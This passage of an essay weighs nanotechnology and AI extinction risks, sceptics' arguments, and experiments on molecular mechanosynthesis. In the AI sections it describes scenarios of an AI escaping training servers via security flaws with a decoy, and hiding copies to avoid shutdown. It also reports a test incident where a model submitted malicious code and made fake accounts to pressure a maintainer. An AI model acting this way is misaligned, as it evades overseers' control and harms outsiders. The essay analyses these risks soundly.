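These precautions would have to be in place beforehand. In one of Freitas's scenarios, airborne machines multiply using sunlight and carbon dioxide, gradually darkening the sky. Instruments that measure sunlight could detect them once they blocked about 1% of it, but they would block all of it only three and a half hours later. Freitas says sensitive dust monitors could raise the alarm much earlier. Machines that multiplied quietly and then attacked all at once would be even harder to stop, because defenders would lose most of their advantages when the attack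 began.

Readers on internet mailing lists quickly found weak points. Lorrey (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, quotes Hal Finney's objection that the 20-month scenario makes no sense because people would eventually notice the machines anyway. Finney thought faster growth was more plausible. He also expected a worldwide defence to arrive far too late, since it would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable. Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, replied that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots. McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned whether all the waste heat would necessarily limit the machines.

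Bradbury's reply deals with finding the machines, but somebody would still have to destroy them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports Freitas's conclusion that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. So Freitas gives good reasons to reject the six-day story, but much weaker ones for thinking an unprepared world would be safe.

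### Why grey goo would not happen by accident

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler presented grey goo as a possible result of a laboratory accident: "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." Phoenix and Drexler argued against this fear in their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summed up the paper's message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*: molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with machines that do not copy themselves.

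Each machine inside a nanofactory would do only one job, so none could copy itself. The factory as a whole could still make the parts for a second factory, so production could grow exponentially without any free-living machines. If something went wrong, the factory might break down or make faulty goods, but its parts could not spread outside and consume plants.

Someone who wanted to make grey goo would have to add everything the factory gets from its surroundings. Phoenix lists some of the extra inventions needed: a tiny mobile factory, a mobile processor for raw materials, a way to harvest them, and a small, efficient computer to control each machine. The machines would also have to be too small to clean up easily. A manufacturer would have no reason to pay for any of this, because it would make the product worse. Freitas independently judged that machines able to consume the whole living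 world were highly unlikely to arise by accident alone.

This is a strong argument that grey goo is unlikely to be made by accident, but it does little to rule out someone making it maliciously. Phoenix thinks that someone will probably try eventually, even though grey goo would serve no practical purpose. Phoenix and Drexler accept that it is physically possible in principle, but they give it a low priority because they think other dangers are more likely and would arrive much sooner.

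### Cheap weapons and an unstable arms race

Phoenix worries most that countries would use nanofactories to invent new weapons and make them in enormous numbers. A factory that could build more factories would let a country expand its arms industry without first building steelworks and training workers. Designers could also develop weapons faster, because they could make a part on the spot, test it and improve it.

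The limits that undermine the six-day scenario do little to weaken the arsenal scenario, because an arsenal does not need to weigh as much as the living world. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a one-gigawatt power station could supply factories making more than 800 tonnes of goods a day, with no noticeable effect on the climate.

Exponential growth would also make small leads valuable. If two countries' factories doubled in number every day, the country that started a week earlier would have 128 times as many as the other, at least until it ran short of materials or energy. Phoenix thinks the fear of falling behind could start an arms race, or tempt a country to attack its rival before the rival had the technology, or to try to impose extremely intrusive surveillance on it instead.

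Where nuclear deterrence works, it works because each side can predict that an attack would bring ruinous retaliation. Phoenix doubts that countries could predict this if weapons and defences kept changing. If countries could not rely on their defences, striking first would look safer than waiting. Gubrud had reached a similar conclusion about evenly matched rivals.

The argument depends heavily on attack being easier than defence. Phoenix believes it would be much easier, given the scale, quantity and variety of possible weapons, but none of these weapons exist. The size of the lead is also uncertain. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, an earlier paper by Phoenix, says nobody can estimate with any certainty how long it would take to get from a first microscopic fabricator to a factory of useful size, because engineers would have to debug and redesign along the way. A country stuck at that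 stage could lose its lead before the doubling began. Even a terrible war of this kind would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe.

The risk could depend on how the technology is developed. Phoenix thinks a secret government programme might take as little as ten years and give outsiders no warning. Hobbyists and academics working openly would progress more gradually, which would give society time to adjust and make it harder for one country to get far ahead. Phoenix once thought the secret programme would be safer. Phoenix also accepts that the threats might never materialise, since people have not pursued many dangerous uses of biotechnology.

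Small groups might also use nanofactories to make weapons. Drexler suggests designing the factories so that they can make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. That could help against a terrorist who buys a factory, but it would not restrain a government that designs its own.

### What Open Philanthropy concluded

Open Philanthropy conducted a "shallow investigation", or brief look at the field, to decide whether these dangers deserved more research. Nick Beckstead wrote it, drawing mainly on conversations with Drexler, Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to the foundation. He also read documents that Drexler provided and listened to three audiobooks. He disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford, and explained that the review relies heavily on Drexler's views because so few other people had studied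 the subject.

The foundation concluded that molecular manufacturing, if anyone developed it, would probably make it substantially easier to create new weapons and to produce them quickly and cheaply. It took seriously the possibility of an arms race, a pre-emptive attack and mass production of weapons by terrorists. But it did not carefully examine the technical arguments about whether molecular manufacturing could work, and it gave no probability of a catastrophe. Two of the five interviewees, Drexler and Phoenix, said dangerous systems might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected them later.

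Jones and Marblestone agreed with Drexler and Phoenix that grey goo was a distant danger, and their agreement is useful because they had not helped write the 2004 paper. The foundation was highly uncertain whether grey goo was possible, how much molecular manufacturing would help someone make it, and whether anyone would want to. It judged that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. Most of the people it spoke to thought that someone following the field closely would very likely see dangerous systems coming, unless a government developed them in secret. Even so, the foundation could not say whether funding faster progress would do more good than harm.

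## The case for dismissing these risks

A sceptic can resist the argument about AI by denying one of its premises, for example by showing that developers would notice a dangerous system in time. Many popular dismissals instead criticise the warning or the people who give it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three of the most common arguments in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. These mostly appear in interviews, blogs and opinion pieces, which seldom spell out every step, so the researchers wrote out the premises themselves. They do not claim that any particular critic holds all of these premises.

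### Talk of extinction as a distraction

The Distraction Argument starts from the harm AI already does. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards warnings of extinction as a diversion by some of the people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather focus on misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the argument, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that talk with these effects distracts people from today's real harms.

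For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm. Politicians have also paid attention to present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that there may be some trade-offs. But their evidence, which consists of a few American policies, search trends and continued funding for AI ethics groups, is too thin to show that alarm about extinction takes nothing away from other causes.

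In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answers that people don't usually tell campaigners to stop talking about climate change in case it harms the discussion of child labour. Both groups of critics also want governments to oversee AI companies. Bengio would see some point in keeping quiet about catastrophe if anyone had a strong argument that it was impossible. The Distraction Argument does not include one, and its premises could all be true even if AI were about to kill everyone.

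The same is true of complaints about motives. A warning can suit a company's interests and still be correct. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. That is a reason to check the paper's reasoning carefully, but not to reject it.

### Human failings and chances to intervene

The Argument from Human Frailty is about where the danger comes from. "Frailty" here covers ignorance, carelessness, greed and malice, in organisations as well as individuals. Leaving out an intermediate conclusion, the argument has four premises:

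1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk in this way, and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that tackling familiar human failings would reduce many of the risks, but they find the last premise unconvincing. Society could work on both problems at once and may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

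The opening premise can also become trivial. If several research teams each make a harmless advance and the combination turns out to be dangerous, a defender of the argument can call the failure to check the combination a human frailty. By that standard every technological disaster comes from frailty, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. Whether people can overcome their failings well enough is also unclear. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent AI researchers, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

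Carlsmith could accept the opening premise without weakening his argument, which already relies on human failings to explain why anyone would use flawed AI. Blaming the risk on those failings is reassuring only if people will soon overcome them.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument challenges the premises about release and correction. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a very short version, about an imaginary all-powerful doomsday computer: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." The first premise of the fuller version is that humanity would have to pass several checkpoints before a superintelligence could threaten it. People would have to build the AI, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. The second premise is that people can intervene at any checkpoint,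 and the conclusion is that they can prevent the disaster.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint after the creation of a superintelligence would help much. An AI that far outclassed people could make money on the financial markets, hack into military networks, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This is a good reply to people who rely on an off switch. It works less well against the AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues, who argue that an AI would want to preserve humanity for as long as it needed people to supply energy and computer chips. Bengio expects that advanced AI could speed up robotics, which might eventually remove this dependence, but that would take some time.

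The checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous and then agree to stop. But new abilities often surprise developers, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Even if all the premises are true, they show only that people could prevent a disaster. Anyone who is reassured by the checkpoints alone is assuming that people will prevent it because they could. The weak warning about nanomachines rests on a similar mistake, the assumption that a disaster will happen because it could.

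LeCun has a more detailed reason to expect that people will intervene successfully. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. According to their reconstruction, LeCun expects AI to reach cat-level intelligence before human-level intelligence, so that engineers can add protections as they go. Engineers made jet engines safe this way over decades. If some AI systems went rogue, people could use good ones against them.

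Truong and colleagues compare this with the position of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Yampolskiy replies that extinction allows no second chance, and that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. That standard seems too high, since people would only need to avoid the bugs that could kill everyone. But the comparison with jet engines also has a weakness, because engineers survived the crashes and could learn from them. Bengio also doubts that good AI would necessarily defeat bad AI, because an attacker may have the advantage. A rogue AI could develop a disease in secret and release it all at once, before defenders had a cure, and unlike a human army it wouldn't have to worry about catching the disease itself.

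### Whether the warnings are scientific

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses the whole subject as speculation. Truong and colleagues reconstruct Andreessen's reasoning in ten premises. Andreessen stated four of them, and the language models supplied the other six to connect the steps. The stated premises are:

- Arguments for existential risk from AI have no testable hypotheses or predictive models, and nothing could prove them false.
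- Claims of this kind are religious speculation, not science.
- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
- The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI that can destroy the world but is so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule would derail it.

Two of the supplied premises are that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim and that a contradictory argument cannot be sound science.

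Truong and colleagues contrast this with Yudkowsky's account, on the same podcast, of how an AI might escape. In his account, developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, so an AI that understood its situation and could find security flaws could get out without asking anyone, leave a decoy behind, and improve itself somewhere less closely watched. Truong and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence.

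Researchers can't run an experiment on human extinction, but they can test many of the steps in the argument that AI could cause it. They can check whether an AI finds security flaws or behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment tested a small part of instrumental convergence. Andreessen's complaint about testability has more force against Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would find some method that no human has thought of. Showing that one method would fail can't refute this claim, because there might always be another. However, the claim that AI will never destroy humanity is no easier to test.

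Bengio accepts that nobody can model the future of AI the way scientists model the climate. The only numbers available are people's estimates, which Bengio considers a useful signal but not enough to base policy on. In a survey from December 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. This is weak evidence about what will happen, but it suggests that many people in the field do not find the claim extraordinary.

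Bengio also uses the 5% figure to answer people who compare the worry to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should persuade a person to believe in God. He replies that 5% is not tiny and that losses can be unacceptable without being infinite.

As for the supposed contradiction, an AI could understand exactly what its makers wanted without having the goal of providing it. Bengio compares it to a team of lawyers who understand what the lawmakers intended but maximise a company's profits while obeying the letter of the law. Some older warnings invited Andreessen's objection by describing a machine that ruins the world by blindly obeying a careless order. Yudkowsky and Soares instead warn that training may never give the AI the intended goal.

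### What failed forecasts show

Forecasts about nanotechnology have a poor record. Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that it would arrive by 2010 was wrong, and so was Joy's forecast about assemblers a year later.

These failures are a reason to distrust the next date from anyone who uses the same method and cannot explain what went wrong. They are also some evidence that the engineering is harder than enthusiasts believed. But they do not show that assemblers are physically impossible, and they do not refute arguments that do not depend on a date, such as Carlsmith's. Pointing out that every past prediction of human extinction has failed does not help either, because no one would be alive to record a correct one.

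Sceptics have also made bad forecasts. Bengio recalls that before ChatGPT appeared, he and most other AI researchers thought such abilities were decades away. A reader who discounts warnings because of failed forecasts should also discount reassurances from people who made this mistake.

Forecasters can also predict a technology accurately but misjudge its social effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, published the essay "What 2026 looks like". According to a guide on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the essay's predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects generally pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. The argument for extinction risk depends on both kinds of prediction, so a good record on technology alone does not make a forecaster reliable about extinction.

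### Shermer's evil machines

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic*, argued in the magazine that AI is not an existential threat. Torres (2017) quotes the article's main claims in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*. Shermer wrote that most prophecies of doom rest on a false analogy between human nature and computers. He thought an "evil" superintelligence would need traits such as greed and vengefulness, which no programmer would bother to include. He also quoted Pinker's complaint that these stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and the science writer Michael Chorost's view that an AI without feelings could not want anything.

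Torres replies that AI safety researchers constantly warn against treating machines as if they were human, and that no serious expert is worried about an evil AI. A heat-seeking missile, for example, pursues its target without any emotion. Pinker also observed that being smart is not the same as wanting something. People who warn about AI agree, and the point is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They are worried about instrumental convergence, which the quoted passages don't address.

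Shermer's one relevant point was that most technologies progress gradually, so people would have time to see a superintelligence coming. Torres answers that AI, unlike cars, can create better versions of itself, which might lead to an explosive increase in intelligence. Torres admits that nobody knows how probable this is, so the disagreement about speed remains open.

Torres also overreaches. Torres argues that giving an AI nearly the right values may not be enough, and compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits in a phone number correctly, which does not reach someone 90% similar to the intended person. But a near miss is harmless in many other cases, and the analogy gives no reason to think that values are more like phone numbers than like those cases.

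### AI as normal technology

The Distraction Argument, the failed forecasts and Shermer's remarks about evil could all be fair even if every premise of the argument about AI were true. The same is true of the complaint that the idea sounds like science fiction, as space travel once did. Andreessen's demand for tests is a reason to be less confident in the premises, but it does not show that any of them is false.

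Other sceptics attack a particular step in the argument for risk. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that molecular assemblers could not work. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) rejects runaway self-improvement because no AI had ever shown it, and the researcher Katja Grace has identified gaps in the reasoning about AI's goals. The Checkpoints Argument and LeCun's case for gradual progress also belong in this group.

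The strongest general case against treating AI as an existential threat comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people should not think of AI as a separate species that is about to become superintelligent. They still expect AI to be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This is also an argument about motives, and it is no more damaging than Gebru's remark about investors.

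Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly because it has to pass through four stages, each of which takes time. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and institutions change their rules and structures. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of programming, where language models are the capability and an AI code editor is the product. According to the AI as Normal Technology guide, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

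Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that greater capability does not automatically bring greater power. Laws, institutions and other limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. People also become more capable as their tools, including AI, improve. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect there to be few real-world tasks at which AI far outperforms people. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

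Finally, they think that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In medicine, for example, malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation already discourage reckless use. If all this is right, AI will not gain the power to overcome humanity, and people will have many chances to correct mistakes.

The progress of AI in 2026 tests some of these claims better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because it concerns the effects of AI, not its abilities. Their position is consistent, but it makes the thesis harder to test, which is Andreessen's objection to the opposing thesis.

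Their prediction about forecasting is easier to check, and recent results come close to refuting it. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in the spring of 2025.

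Adoption has also been much faster inside AI companies than in hospitals. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) calls this a real possibility, while *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that AI can assist with research without being able to sustain self-improvement by itself.

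The most doubtful part of their case is the idea that risks arise when people deploy AI and not while they are developing it. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI escapes from the computers on which its makers are training it, so slow adoption elsewhere would protect nobody. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes an AI attacking outsiders during a test. In July, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute says no harm resulted. The incident shows that an AI can act against outsiders before anyone has put it to ordinary use, but because those safeguards were off, it does not show that ordinary safeguards fail.

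METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. If so, the low risk so far is little evidence that ordinary safeguards would control a much more capable AI.

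## Can molecular assemblers be built?

Fears of grey goo and of arsenals built by nanofactories both assume that machines can build things by positioning molecules. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes, said machines could not do this. Smalley championed ordinary nanotechnology and worried that talk of its dangers would reduce public support for it. He and Drexler argued about assemblers in print from 2001 to 2003, when nobody could test their claims in a laboratory. A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has now done some of the experiments.

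### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley published his objections in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001). When two molecules react, the atoms around the new bond all shift, and the position of each affects the others. Smalley concluded that an assembler would have to control many atoms at once, each with its own manipulator. But the manipulators' fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to all fit in the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger firmly enough to travel with it may not come off. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal, a computational physicist, compares this to laying bricks by gluing each one to your hand, gluing it to the wall, and then ripping your hand away.

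Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and others replied within months that their designs had no such fingers. Many reactions need only two partners, so a machine could fix one to a surface and bring up the other on the end of a single tool. The other atoms would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. The group accepted that some reactive groups would stick to the tool, but saw no reason to think all of them would. They also argued that ribosomes, which position molecules and join them into proteins in every living cell, could not work if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental obstacles.

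The ribosome disproves the claim that physics forbids any machine from building molecules by positioning their parts. It does not show that a machine could build diamond, because a ribosome works in water and repeatedly makes one kind of bond between ready-made parts.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men in a chemists' magazine. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought that enzymes worked only in water, and living things cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the reacting molecules together and keep others away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, "but most of the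 time it won't be the reaction you want". He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

The claim about water was the weakest part of Smalley's case, because chemists routinely make complicated molecules in other liquids. Drexler wrote in June 2004 that he had heard of no scientist willing to endorse the claim, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004). Smalley's point about the short list was much stronger, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations. He said that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but Open Philanthropy later found it hard to locate nanoscientists who knew his work well, which suggests that few experts had checked it.

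The letters between Drexler and Smalley left open how many reactions a machine could carry out reliably by positioning molecules, and only experiments could answer that. Richard Jones, a physicist who was himself a critic of Drexler, wrote on his blog, Soft Machines, that he did not think Smalley had delivered a "killer blow". Drexler had ended his first letter by quoting Smalley's own remark that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, while one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. The first half applies to Drexler, who estimated in 1995 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive around 2015.

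### Thermal motion and surface forces

Jones had a separate objection. He accepted that living cells prove that some kind of advanced nanotechnology is possible, but he did not think they prove that Drexler's kind is. Biological machines work differently from factory machines. The protein kinesin, which hauls cargo around inside cells, is soft and flexible. Water molecules constantly buffet it, and it works by changing shape and using the buffeting. A machine with rigid gears and arms would have to resist the buffeting.

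How much this matters depends on stiffness. Heat makes any arm wobble, and for an arm that behaves like a spring the typical size of the wobble is

σ = √(*k*ᴮ*T* / *s*)

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *s* is the stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Such an arm could not reliably choose one atom over its neighbour. An arm a hundred times stiffer wobbles by only 0.02 nanometres, which is good enough. This is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond and similar materials. Thermal motion is therefore not a proof that assemblers are impossible, but it makes them hard to start. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the first-stage device he had in mind, a sort of 3D printer made of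 biological molecules, would not be stiff enough to position small molecules accurately.

Surfaces are the other difficulty. Smaller objects have more surface relative to their volume, so forces that hardly affect a car engine can make tiny parts stick together. Atoms on a freshly made surface may also rearrange themselves or react with whatever touches them. A nanofactory would need to keep its interior almost perfectly clean while continually taking in raw materials. Drexler proposes capping exposed surfaces with hydrogen and sorting the incoming molecules, but nobody has built a working version of either system in a machine of this kind.

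In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), Jones wrote that the grey goo scenario was probably wrong but that "radical nanotechnology" could still bring great benefits. He expected progress to come from imitating the soft machinery of cells. A decade later he told Open Philanthropy that he could not see how engineers would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he could not rule it out on technical grounds. His claim is more modest than Smalley's and has held up better.

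### Two official reviews

In a long 2004 report on nanotechnology, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering said they had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that molecular assemblers were possible, and no interest from industry or mainstream science in developing them. But Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the report, 28 and 109, dealt with the subject. Their sources were the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. The pages also seem to be about the small mobile assemblers of *Engines of Creation*, so it is unclear whether the criticism applies to nanofactories.

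The US Congress asked the National Academies whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules jostle until they settle into a stable pattern, as water molecules do when water freezes. The committee assigned to the question easily concluded that self-assembly was feasible for materials and simple devices, and chose to consider more ambitious systems as well. Its report, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), covers those systems in about four pages.

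The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it concluded that the range of possible reactions, the error rates, the speed and the energy efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". One reason was that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. Another was that a model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, published 41 years before a rocket reached space, and to studies of space elevators, which would hang from cables of a material nobody can yet produce.

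Writers on both sides have claimed more support from these reviews than the reviews provide. The British report is too brief to count as a refutation. The American report found no mistake, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because four pages allow only a limited check. It did sensibly recommend funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theoretical models.

### The attempt on diamond

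Freitas and Merkle were already trying to develop such experiments. In the early 2000s they started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and then build a nanofactory. They hoped to complete the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. According to titotal, they received much less money than they wanted, and every publication on the project's list was theoretical or computational.

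In one of these studies, theorists designed a tool made of small diamond-like cages with a pair of carbon atoms at the tip. The tool would lower the pair onto a diamond surface, let it bond, and pull away. Two germanium atoms would hold the pair, because carbon bonds less strongly to germanium than to carbon, which should make release easier.

In the simulation, the carbon pair bonded readily to the diamond, releasing about 3 electronvolts of energy. (The typical thermal energy at room temperature is about a fortieth of an electronvolt.) Removing the tool was harder. Pulling could supply the roughly 5 electronvolts needed, but the system had lower energy if the carbon came away with the tool than if it stayed on the diamond. The pair stuck to the germanium tool in four simulated attempts out of five, and to a silicon version every time. This was Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem, appearing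 in his opponents' own calculations. In a later, more detailed simulation by the collaboration, the germanium tool released the pair every time, which surprised titotal.

The study also found that two tools could fuse if their tips met, and that a tip could become useless by pulling hydrogen off a neighbouring tool. A nanofactory with huge numbers of these tools would have to keep them apart.

Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham was the only experimental team to join the project. Moriarty, a physicist, had criticised the proposals in detail in 2004 but thought they deserved a test. His group began work in 2008, using an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip. After about ten months they had only a few blurred images and gave up on diamond.

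Moriarty told titotal that the main trouble was the microscope's tip. Researchers who work on silicon can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface or applying a pulse of voltage. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there, and move it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon forms large, flat terraces when heated to about 1,200°C and cooled. The group switched to silicon and flipped atoms on its surface back and forth by mechanical force alone, which is mechanochemistry but did not involve adding any atoms.

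In 2023 titotal judged that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead". Its supporters had not placed even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty added that no one had used any kind of scanning probe microscope to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Both judgements were reasonable given the published evidence, but CBN, whose research team included Freitas and Merkle, was about to publish a different approach.

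### Turning the microscope upside down

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip less than a nanometre from a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons leak across the gap, and the current changes so steeply with distance that the instrument can map single atoms. The tip can also move atoms, as IBM researchers demonstrated in 1990 by spelling the company's name in xenon. However, the experimenter usually doesn't know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and the arrangement may change during the work. This is a serious problem for using the tip as a chemical tool.

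*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by swapping the roles of the two surfaces. The moving probe is a tiny silicon pyramid that ends in a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. It faces a silicon surface scattered with tall molecules. When the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. The researchers build structures on the probe, using the molecules both to image it and to carry out chemical reactions on it. Chemists make the molecules in advance, so their structure is known, and the researchers can change tips by moving the probe to a fresh molecule.

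Each molecule has three legs that attach to the surface, a pair of carbon atoms pointing up, and a rigid cage containing one germanium atom. An iodine atom caps the carbon pair and keeps it from reacting until the researchers need the tool. This also reduces the problem of tools spoiling one another.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed single hydrogen atoms from the hydrogen-coated silicon probe. They raised the voltage until the iodine came off, lined up the exposed carbon with a chosen hydrogen atom, and set the voltage to zero. Then they moved the surfaces 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre) closer together, going 50 picometres further on each new attempt. In the example they describe, the hydrogen moved to the carbon at 350 picometres.

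Calculations showed that the hydrogen would have about 2 electronvolts less energy on the carbon than on the silicon, but that at the larger distance it would have to cross a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to get there. The experiment ran at 4.4 kelvins (about −269°C), where that barrier is some 3,000 times the typical thermal energy, so heat could not have driven the reaction. Pushing the surfaces closer together drove it by removing the barrier. The reaction succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

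### Placing carbon atoms on silicon

Removing an atom is easier than building something. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, described how they had used the same tools to add carbon. The procedure was:

1. Use pulses of voltage to knock two hydrogen atoms off the silicon, one on each side of a trough between rows of atoms. This leaves two silicon atoms ready to form bonds.
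2. Remove the iodine cap from a tool, away from the building site.
3. Position the tool opposite the bare silicon atoms, set the voltage to zero, and bring the surfaces together. Retreat and take an image, then go 50 picometres deeper, until the image shows that the tool has changed.
4. Move to a fresh tool and use it to inspect the result.

In the group's simulations, the outer carbon atom first bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the surfaces separate, the bond between the germanium and the carbon breaks. The carbon pair stays behind, tips over the trough, and bonds to the other silicon atom.

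The researchers placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, using 18 carbon atoms in all. The placed pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvins. The group also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms that no one had reported before. By repeating these operations they built two such chains side by side:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
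| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

The most common identified failure, in 9 of the 351 attempts, was that the tool took a hydrogen atom from the silicon instead of depositing its carbon.

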